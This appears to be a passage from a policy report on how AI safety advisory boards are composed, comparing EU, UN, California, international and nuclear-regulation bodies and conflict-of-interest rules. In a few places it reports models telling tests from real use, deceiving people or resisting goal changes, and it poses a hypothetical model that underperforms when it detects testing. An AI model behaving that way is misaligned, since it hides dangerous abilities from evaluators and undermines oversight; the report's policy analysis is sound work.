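The International AI Safety Report reviews research on general-purpose AI for governments, somewhat as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change does for climate science. Governments commissioned it at the 2023 AI safety summit at Bletchley Park, England. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the University of Montreal, chairs it. More than 100 experts contributed to the second edition, published in February 2026.

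The report's rules separate authorship from influence more clearly than those of any other body discussed here. More than 30 countries and international organisations nominated members of an advisory panel, who could comment on drafts. Company employees and civil society groups could also review the drafts, but the writers had full discretion over the content. In exchange, they gave up the right to recommend policies in the report.

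The second edition of the International AI Safety Report judged that the systems of early 2026 lacked the abilities needed for a loss of control but were improving at relevant ones, such as working independently for long periods. It also found that models had become more likely to distinguish tests from real use, so a dangerous ability might go unnoticed before release. It reported that experts disagreed about how likely loss of control was, and did not take a side. In 2019, members of the EU group had faced the same disagreement and cut the topic to a footnote. The international report explained the disagreement and the evidence behind it at length, perhaps because it did not require anyone to sign it.

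The report's independence has limits. Britain's AI Security Institute runs its secretariat, and *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) notes critics' concern that such institutes' close ties to industry might affect their impartiality. The report could also be biased towards overstating the risks. Bengio signed a 2023 open letter calling for a pause in training the most powerful models, and in 2025 he founded a nonprofit, LawZero, to develop safer AI. He has no obvious financial reason to exaggerate the risks, but people who disagree with him could fairly ask whether a more sceptical chair would have recruited the same writers.

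Governments can also ignore the report. The United States backed the first edition in January 2025 but not the second.

### Explaining the differences

The table sets out how the four bodies treated the same topics.

| | EU expert group, 2019 | EU code, July 2025 | California, June 2025 | International report, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside testing | Audits, possibly compulsory for systems with large effects | Normally required for the riskiest models | Recommended, with protection for researchers | Reviews the evidence but recommends nothing |
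| Incident reporting | Reporting of harmful effects, in voluntary guidelines | Within 2 to 15 days | Compulsory for developers, voluntary for users | Reviews current practice |
| Whistleblowers | Protection, in voluntary guidelines | No retaliation by companies that sign | Legal protection | No recommendation |
| Loss of control | A footnote | One of four risks companies must assess | A growing concern | Discussed at length, likelihood disputed |

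The bodies with fewer company members generally asked more of frontier developers than the US federal panels did, which fits the idea that having company members weakens a body's advice. But this comparison has many of the same problems as the comparison between the federal panels.

The AI Act probably explains much of the code's strictness. It already required developers of the riskiest models to assess and reduce systemic risks, so the chairs only had to decide how companies should do this. The Homeland Security board had no such law behind it, so its framework would have been voluntary even if the thirteen chairs had written it.

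Each body's mandate also shaped its advice, as it had for the EU expert group's second report. The international report gives no advice on whistleblowers because its writers are not allowed to give any. Newsom had just vetoed a bill when he appointed California's working group, so its leaders may have seen their job as setting out principles for the next bill.

The later date most likely explains the change on loss of control. In 2019, no company offered anything like a general-purpose AI agent, and serious academics could call the idea science fiction. By 2025, developers were publishing tests in which their own models deceived people or resisted changes to their goals. The companies that lobbied over the code focused on discrimination and copyright, and loss of control stayed on the main list in every version.

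The three recent bodies also had members in common. Bengio, who chairs the international report, led one of the code's four working groups. Rishi Bommasani, a Stanford researcher, was vice-chair of another, a lead writer of the California report, and a contributor to the first edition of the international report. The three bodies' agreement on loss of control is therefore weaker evidence than agreement among groups with no members in common. A government that replaced company executives with these experts would remove some conflicts of interest, but it might get the views of one fairly small research community.

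## Designs for an AI safety board

Besides replacing executives with professors, a government can change the advice it gets on AI by keeping company staff on a board without giving them votes, setting up separate bodies for experts and interest groups, or letting members see companies' test results. Governments have tried all of these measures, often in fields other than AI. Companies or officials can find ways around most of them, and each has drawbacks.

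### Rules about members

The simplest rule is a cap on industry's share of the seats. It costs almost nothing, and anyone with a membership list can check it if the rule defines industry clearly. On the European committee that drafts technical standards for the AI Act, the definition would determine whether the membership met a 50% cap. Euronews reported in January 2025 that 54 of the committee's 143 members represented companies and 24 represented consultancies. Industry's share would be 38% if only companies counted and 55% if consultancies did too. Civil society held 9% of the seats, and Corporate Europe Observatory's *Bias baked in* (2025) describes civil society groups in European standard-setting as underfunded as well as outnumbered.

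A cap of one half may be too high, since three of nine members could block most warranted requirements in the earlier voting example.

Many organisations that write medical guidelines require most of a committee's members to have no conflict of interest. Campsall, Colizza and colleagues (2016), in *Financial Relationships between Organizations That Produce Clinical Practice Guidelines*, found this rule at 41 of the 60 organisations that described their procedures. Yet 25 of the 41 had a guideline from 2012 for which most committee members disclosed financial ties to drug or device companies. Some of the 25 may not have broken their own rule, because the survey took place in 2013 and 2014 and they could have adopted the rule after publishing the guideline, or they may not have counted every tie as a conflict. Only 15 of the 60 had a procedure for dealing with violations. A cap on AI board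 members with conflicts of interest would need someone other than the appointing official to check compliance, and a penalty for violations, such as barring the board from publishing until officials restore the balance.

The same study contains some evidence that conflict rules change advice. Campsall and colleagues asked about 18 possible procedures, and each additional one an organisation used was associated with 9% fewer recommendations in favour of patented products and 32% more against them. The rules may not have caused the difference, because an organisation that distrusts drug companies might both adopt strict rules and write cautious guidelines. The study also did not test whether the cautious guidelines were better for patients.

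A government can deny industry representatives a vote, as the FDA does, instead of limiting their seats. The other members can still ask company staff questions. Removing the vote has little effect on a body that rarely votes, and on the broadband committee the most disputed changes were made by rewriting the draft. Thirty-six of the 60 guideline organisations therefore stopped members with conflicts from deliberating, drafting or voting on related recommendations. *Developing clinical practice guidelines* (Eccles, Grimshaw and colleagues, 2012) describes a further step, in which manufacturers, patients and insurers present evidence and objections at an open forum and the group then deliberates in private. The disadvantage is that companies can prepare their testimony carefully and aren't there to answer better questions that members think of later.

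Excluding people with conflicts of interest removes more influence but also more knowledge, as the drug committees found when their expertise fell after 2007. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) instead decides case by case. According to the Federal Register's *Request for Qualified Candidates for Appointment to the Advisory Committee* (2026), candidates for its reactor safety committee may have financial interests in the nuclear industry. The NRC considers how much of the committee's work they would have to sit out because of those interests, and it may require them to sell shares or give up contracts and grants. Deciding case by case keeps some useful people, but a lenient official could accept almost anyone.

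Officials can also narrow the definition of a conflict of interest. A draft of the rules for the EU's scientific panel on AI required members to have none, according to LexisNexis' *EU AI Act secondary legislation* (2025). The final version requires independence from AI providers.

A cooling-off period keeps people off a board for some time after they leave a company. The European Food Safety Authority uses a two-year period and checks every expert's declared interests for conflicts, as EFSA's *Trusted science* explains. The EU's AI panel has no such period. One of its members, Miles Brundage, left OpenAI in October 2024, about 20 months before his appointment, so a two-year rule would have excluded him. AI changes so fast that someone who has been away for two years has lost much of the inside knowledge that made them useful. Former employees can also be a company's best-informed critics.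 A ban on joining an AI company soon after serving on the board might be more useful, because it would discourage members from trying to please a future employer.

Disclosure rules exclude nobody from a board, but they do not remove bias, and they often miss money that goes to a member's institution. Campsall and colleagues found that 60 of 95 organisations that produce medical guidelines received funds from drug or device companies, but only four of their 290 guidelines disclosed such funding. A campaigner on an AI board could truthfully declare no income from AI companies even if one of them funded half of her organisation's budget.

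Many critics of industry cannot afford to take part, and paid seats address that problem. In Statewatch's *Joint letter to challenge the delay and limited transparency*, civil society groups and many academic researchers told the EU that their funding is limited and uncertain. Paying five civil society members $800 a day for 50 days a year would cost a board $200,000 a year, a little over half of what the average US advisory committee cost in fiscal year 2017.

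Paying civil society members may not be enough to give them much influence. Eccles and colleagues describe a British programme in which individual patients on guideline groups spoke rarely and struggled with the technical language, and the groups did not act on their contributions. A professional patient advocate was more confident, and workshops that explained the technical material helped other patients make relevant suggestions. An AI board would probably need to fund technical advice for its civil society members as well as pay them for their time. The government could still weaken the rule by choosing groups that share its views.

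### Who is left without industry money

The number of experts who would remain eligible under a strict exclusion rule depends mostly on how far back it applies. A lifetime ban would exclude most academic computer scientists, because most have at some point worked for large technology companies or received funding from them.

A ban on current jobs and contracts excludes far fewer people. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) bars members of the scientific panel, during their term, from working for an AI provider or having a contract with one that could affect their independence. The Commission still found 60 experts. It says most are academics and the others come from public bodies, independent research and civil society.

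Some of the 60 may still benefit from industry money. A company that funds a university laboratory may have its contract with the university, not with the professor in charge of the laboratory. The rule does not mention shares either, although members must publicly declare any interest that might seem to compromise them.

Excluding everyone who benefits indirectly from industry money would also affect nonprofits. Dustin Moskovitz, one of the largest private funders of AI safety research, was an early investor in Anthropic. A board that counted his grants as industry money would exclude many of the specialists who study loss of control.

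The remaining candidates would include government scientists, retired engineers, academics with only public funding, and experts in related subjects such as biosecurity and accident investigation. They could judge whether a company's safety argument makes sense. But few would have worked with the newest models before release, so they would depend heavily on what companies showed them.

### The EU's two bodies

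The AI Act gives experts and interest groups separate advisory bodies. The Scientific Panel advises national authorities and the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces the rules on general-purpose AI. The Advisory Forum represents companies, campaigners and researchers, and advises the Commission and a board of national officials. The Commission appointed both on June 1, 2026 (European Commission, *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support*, 2026).

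Members of the Scientific Panel serve two-year terms, which the Commission can renew. The Commission had to choose between one and three citizens of each country in the European Economic Area that had a suitable applicant. People from elsewhere can hold at most a fifth of the 60 seats, or 12. They hold 11, so the Commission may have wanted more experts from countries such as the United States, where most of the leading developers are.

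The panel has two unusual powers. First, it can ask the AI Office to obtain documents from a company. The request must come from a member whom the Commission has put in charge of a task, and at least a third of the panel must approve it. Second, it can send the AI Office a "qualified alert", a formal warning that a model may pose a serious risk. This needs a majority (31 votes). An alert allows the Commission to demand information, evaluate the model and ask the company to take measures, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026).

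The rules limit both powers. Only the member in charge and two colleagues may see the documents, so the other 57 would have to vote on an alert without seeing the main evidence. To protect trade secrets, the AI Office can refuse a request. Shrishak's *Submission to the European Commission on the establishment of the Scientific Panel* urged the Commission to delete the references to trade secrets because members already have a duty of confidentiality, but the final rules kept those references. The AI Office has two weeks to process a request or an alert, but the two weeks start only when it considers the file complete.

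The AI Office also influences what the panel works on. Members can prepare an alert on their own initiative, but the Commission pays them only for tasks that the AI Office has requested.

The panel has done little in public so far. On October 9, 2026, it held a special meeting on incidents in which people lost control of models, how well people can monitor models, and self-improving AI. The Commission's page on the panel, updated in November, does not mention any alert. Its members nominated Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh as chair. Bengio is also a member, so the European panel shares at least one prominent expert with the International AI Safety Report.

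The Advisory Forum has 174 appointed members, selected from more than 700 applicants, and five permanent members. The permanent members are the EU's agencies for fundamental rights and for cybersecurity, and three standards organisations. The law requires a balance between commercial and non-commercial interests, and between small and large companies (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *The Advisory Forum*, 2026).

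ECNL's *Four things to know about the EU AI Act Advisory Forum* (2026) reports that only 36 of the forum's 174 members represent organisations registered as non-profit. ECNL, a civil society group with a seat on the forum, argues that this gives public interest groups only a fifth of the seats. That does not necessarily break the law, because universities may also count as non-commercial. A body of 174 people is too large for detailed discussion. Eccles and colleagues report that eight to ten members is generally thought to be best for a small working group. Much will therefore depend on who sits on the forum's subgroups.

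The forum has already lost influence through delay. The Commission took about nine months after applications closed to choose the members, and during that time it worked on guidelines for banned and high-risk uses of AI without the forum's advice. The forum first met on June 19, according to FRA (2026), and in July it still had no co-chairs or voting rules. The forum gives opinions only when the Commission or the national officials ask for them.

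A separate forum gives companies a place to argue their case, which may reduce the pressure to seat them among the experts. But companies can also influence the rules by helping to draft technical standards. The Commission must consult the forum before it requests new standards, but it then leaves the drafting to committees like the one where companies and consultancies held 55% of the seats.

### The UN's scientific panel

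The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI includes both company employees and academics, and relies mainly on disclosure to manage their conflicts of interest. The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) gave it 40 members, who serve three-year terms in a personal capacity. Candidates had to disclose financial, professional and personal interests, and members must keep doing so. The Secretary-General chose a list of candidates from more than 2,600 applicants, and the General Assembly appointed them in February 2026, according to the United Nations' *FAQ*.

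No more than two members of the panel may have the same nationality or affiliation. This stops a single company from dominating it, but twenty companies could still fill all 40 seats by supplying two people each.

Companies have few seats on the UN's AI panel. Oweke, in *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, counts four members whose main jobs are at large US technology companies. The United Nations' *Panel Members* lists people from Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Salesforce. Counting a managing director at the Russian bank Sberbank, a co-founder of Multiverse Computing and the head of CoastGIS would raise the total to seven, or 18% of the panel.

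The United Nations describes the members of its Scientific Panel on AI as "independent of any government, company or institution". They may speak for themselves, but some still have employers that the panel's findings could affect. *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report* (Tucker, Dignum and colleagues, 2026) criticizes the panel for not publishing its members' declarations of interests. The panel has named its donors (Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund) but has not disclosed the amounts or conditions of their funding. The European Medicines Agency, by contrast, has a searchable database of its experts' interests. Tucker and colleagues stress that the missing information is not evidence of industry capture. They want the panel to publish the declarations and set up a committee that can exclude members from discussions where they have a conflict of interest.

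The panel published a preliminary report in July 2026. Its members noted that none of them endorsed every point, but did not explain who disagreed about what. Tucker and colleagues also object to the prominence of catastrophic risk, which they think may reflect the research interests of well-known members. Dignum had a similar disagreement in 2019, when she threatened to leave the EU's expert group over its section on long-term risks. The panel could help readers judge Tucker and colleagues' criticism by publishing its reasons for choosing its topics.

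A board with independent members can still depend on evidence from AI developers. The panel warned that developers carry out many safety assessments of their own systems, but Tucker and colleagues point out that the panel's claims about AI's abilities also rely heavily on evidence from developers and people close to them. The General Assembly gave the panel no power to demand other evidence.

Governments can influence the panel too, since they appoint its members. According to the Inquirer, the United States objected to the "nontransparent way" the UN had chosen them. According to Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel*, Ukraine raised a possible conflict of interest involving an expert nominated by Russia. Oweke writes that governments did not want the UN's digital technology office to run the secretariat, but that office now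 coordinates it. The UN says the secretariat does not direct the scientific work and that the panel's findings need no UN approval. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change has less freedom, because governments approve the summaries of its reports line by line.

### National Academies committees

A US agency that wants independent advice can pay the National Academies to set up a committee. The Academies are private nonprofit bodies of scientists, engineers and doctors. They choose the committee's members, which makes it harder for the agency to pick people who will give the answer it wants.

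These committees are exempt from FACA's ordinary rules, but the Act sets separate conditions for them. The Academies must publish the names and short biographies of the people they intend to appoint and give the public a chance to comment. They must try not to appoint anyone with a relevant conflict of interest unless the conflict is unavoidable and they disclose it. The committee must gather evidence from outsiders in open meetings, though it can deliberate in private. Outside experts review the draft, and the Academies publish the main reviewers' names with the report.

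This arrangement would suit an AI board that hears companies as witnesses. But the agency usually pays for the study and negotiates its question, so it can still keep a subject out of it. Studies also often take more than a year, and developers may release several new models in that time.

The Academies' conflict rules also have gaps. In 2017, Sheldon Krimsky and Tim Schwab reported that six of the 20 members of an Academies committee on genetically engineered crops had financial conflicts that the committee's report did not disclose. The Academies' policy covered only current interests, so the dispute was partly about which ties should count as conflicts.

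### The reactor safety committee

The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards is probably the closest American model for a technical AI safety board. It reviews safety standards and the safety of proposed reactors for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). It is independent of the NRC's staff and reports directly to the commissioners, who appoint its members, according to the NRC's *Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards*. Members serve four-year terms, normally no more than three, according to the NRC's *ACRS Membership*. They spend about 100 days a year on the work, far more than the members of most advisory bodies.

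In June 1956, the committee advised the Atomic Energy Commission, the NRC's predecessor, that it did not have enough information to be sure a proposed reactor near Detroit would be safe there. The commission approved construction two months later without publishing this advice. After a dispute over the reactor, Congress made the committee permanent by law in 1957 and required it to publish its reports on reactor applications. Part of the reactor's fuel melted in 1966. Nobody was hurt, and the accident does not show that the committee had foreseen its cause, but the episode shows why a law might require a board to publish its advice.

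The law protects the committee's existence better than the scope of its work. In May 2025, President Trump ordered the NRC to cut the committee's work to the legal minimum and focus it on issues that are "unique, novel and noteworthy". The committee can no longer take up problems at operating reactors on its own initiative. In January 2026 it was considering two such issues, including the restart of the Palisades plant in Michigan, and the commissioners had referred both, according to the NRC's *ACRS Full Committee and Subcommittee Structure* (2026).

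The committee has also shrunk, from 12 members five or six years ago to nine in April 2026. Bailey (2026) told the commissioners in *Request to Solicit for the Appointment of a New Member* that three members' terms end in mid-2027, and that one of the three is the only specialist in advanced reactor fuels. Finding a replacement can take a year. Meanwhile, the number of applications is growing, and the NRC has new 18-month deadlines for reviewing reactor designs, according to E&E News' *How the NRC lost its independence*.

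The committee's leaders defended the changes at a public meeting with the commissioners in June (NRC, *Meeting with Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards*, 2026). The chairman, Greg Halnon, said the committee was "not a gate" that applicants had to pass through. One member now recommends whether a document needs review, where previously every member read it first. The vice-chairman, Dave Petti, said the new approach takes less time and allows more focus. It may well be more efficient, but the commissioners choose the committee's members and much of its agenda, so its leaders had reasons to support the changes in public.

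Their examples also suggest that the reviews are still useful. Petti said that, in rare cases, applicants had changed or dropped basic design requirements without good reasons, which could make accidents more likely. He also said that one company had marked so much of its application as proprietary that members had to view it on a screen and could not discuss what they saw in the open meeting. An AI board would probably have to deal with confidential information more often, because details of a dangerous ability can help criminals as well as competitors.

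The Energy Innovation Reform Project (2026), a critic of nuclear regulation, recommends narrowing the committee's role further, to novel and high-risk issues, and setting up a separate committee for stakeholders. The EU divides the roles in a similar way.

Limiting reviews to novel issues could work badly for AI. Each model may be only slightly more capable than the one before, so a board could skip ten small upgrades that together create a serious new danger. The board would need to compare each model with the last one it reviewed, not just with the previous release.

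### Powers and procedure

Giving several authorities the right to appoint members makes it harder for one official to determine a board's advice by choosing who sits on it. Congress split appointments this way for the National Security Commission on AI. SB 1047, the vetoed California bill, would have created a nine-member Board of Frontier Models. The governor would have appointed five members, one from the AI industry, one from the open-source community, and one expert each in AI safety, weapons and cybersecurity. Leaders in the legislature would have chosen the other four, including two academics. The bill guaranteed industry only one seat, but a governor could also have given the open-source seat to an employee of a company that releases its models openly. The board would not have been purely advisory, because it would also have approved some regulations.

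Three federal proposals on frontier AI were before Congress in December 2026: the FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and a draft called the SAFE AI Act. Transformer, a news site on AI policy, reported in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models. None is law, so Congress could still specify in any of them who appoints the regulator's outside advisers and how many may come from AI companies. Without such rules, a commerce secretary could appoint another panel of executives.

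Staggered fixed terms slow down the replacement of a whole board. Suppose nine members serve six-year terms, and three seats fall vacant every two years. An official who wanted a new majority would have to wait for the second round of vacancies. But this works only if officials cannot dismiss members early, the way Kennedy dismissed members of the vaccine committee. The EU's rules give the Commission a narrower power to dismiss experts who no longer meet the conditions of appointment. However, all 60 experts' terms end in 2028, when the Commission could replace the entire panel. Long terms also have a drawback in a field like AI, because a member who began a six-year term in December 2020 would have joined the board almost two years before ChatGPT came out.

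A board's own staff can write drafts and check companies' claims. The reactor committee has a separate office within the NRC. The AI Office and the Commission's research service provide the EU panel's secretariat, so the AI Office helps to organise the work of the panel that advises it. A separate staff costs more, and officials can still underfund it.

Officials can judge from published dissents how strongly a board supports its advice. Dissents would be more useful if members had to state which facts they dispute and which risks they are willing to accept. This rule would not help if members settled on vague wording to avoid dissent, so a board could also publish its earlier drafts. But companies may share less information with a board if it publishes more of its work.

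FACA already requires the President to respond to public reports from presidential committees such as PCAST. Within a year of receiving one, he must tell Congress what he proposes to do about it or why he will do nothing. A year is a long time in AI policy, and the duty does not cover unpublished advice. The Clean Air Act is stricter, requiring the EPA to explain itself when it proposes an air standard that differs in an important way from its advisers' recommendations. Under the EU's rules, the AI Office must give the scientific panel reasons for refusing a request for company documents, but not for closing an alert about a dangerous model.

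### Three boards and one question

Suppose a company wants to release a new model without outside testing. In the company's own tests, the model's hacking ability was below the level the company considers dangerous. But the engineers noticed that in a tenth of the tests, the model seemed to recognise that it was being tested and performed worse. The government asks a board whether outsiders should test the model before release.

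An executive-led council would know how long outside testing takes, what it costs and how a delay would affect the company. Some members may have seen similar problems in their own models, though they might not want to say so in front of competitors. But members may never hear about the suspicious tests, because chief executives usually see summaries. Their companies would also have to follow any general rule on testing so, as in the voting example, the council's advice against testing would be weaker evidence than its advice in favour, unless it proposed a test that only large companies could afford. Officials should still take seriously any facts that others can check, such as a shortage of qualified testers.

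An expert panel that hears companies as witnesses would be more likely to ask how the model behaved during the tests. If it could read the full records and question the engineers, it would probably find the problem. It might miss practical obstacles that the company did not mention and give little thought to people who would benefit from an earlier release. Officials could give real weight to its advice on whether the company's tests were reliable, whether that advice was favorable or not. They should still check what the members had argued before, because members who have long campaigned for outside testing will probably recommend it whatever the records show.

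A balanced stakeholder board might have three members from AI companies, three from organisations that use AI and three from unions and public interest groups. A hospital's head of computing could point out that hospitals take two months to fix newly discovered security flaws, so a model that finds flaws quickly could endanger patients even if it only just crossed the danger line. Few people on the other two boards would know this. But most members of the stakeholder board could not judge the company's tests without expert help.

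Medical research offers some support for mixed boards. Eccles and colleagues cite a review that found five studies comparing single-discipline groups with mixed ones, and the mixed groups made more conservative recommendations in all five. People who performed a procedure also tended to approve of it in more situations than others did. AI developers may similarly be too ready to approve releases, but the studies had no independent standard for judging which medical groups were right.

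The table summarises how an official might read each board's advice.

| Board | It recommends outside testing | It recommends release without outside testing |
|---|---|---|
| Executive-led council | Strong evidence, unless the test would mainly burden smaller rivals | Weak evidence, apart from facts that others can check |
| Expert panel with companies as witnesses | Good evidence if members saw the full records and had not already taken a side | Good evidence about the tests, but less about how much risk the public would accept |
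| Balanced stakeholder board | Strong evidence if company members agreed to a specific test, weak if everyone signed a vague text | Strong evidence if the public interest members agreed after seeing the records |

All three boards could give the wrong advice if the company sent them only a one-page summary of its results. The summary could truthfully state that the model stayed below the danger threshold but omit the tests in which it performed below its ability. Even well-chosen members might then approve the release, so a right to see the full records could matter more in this case than which of the three boards is used.
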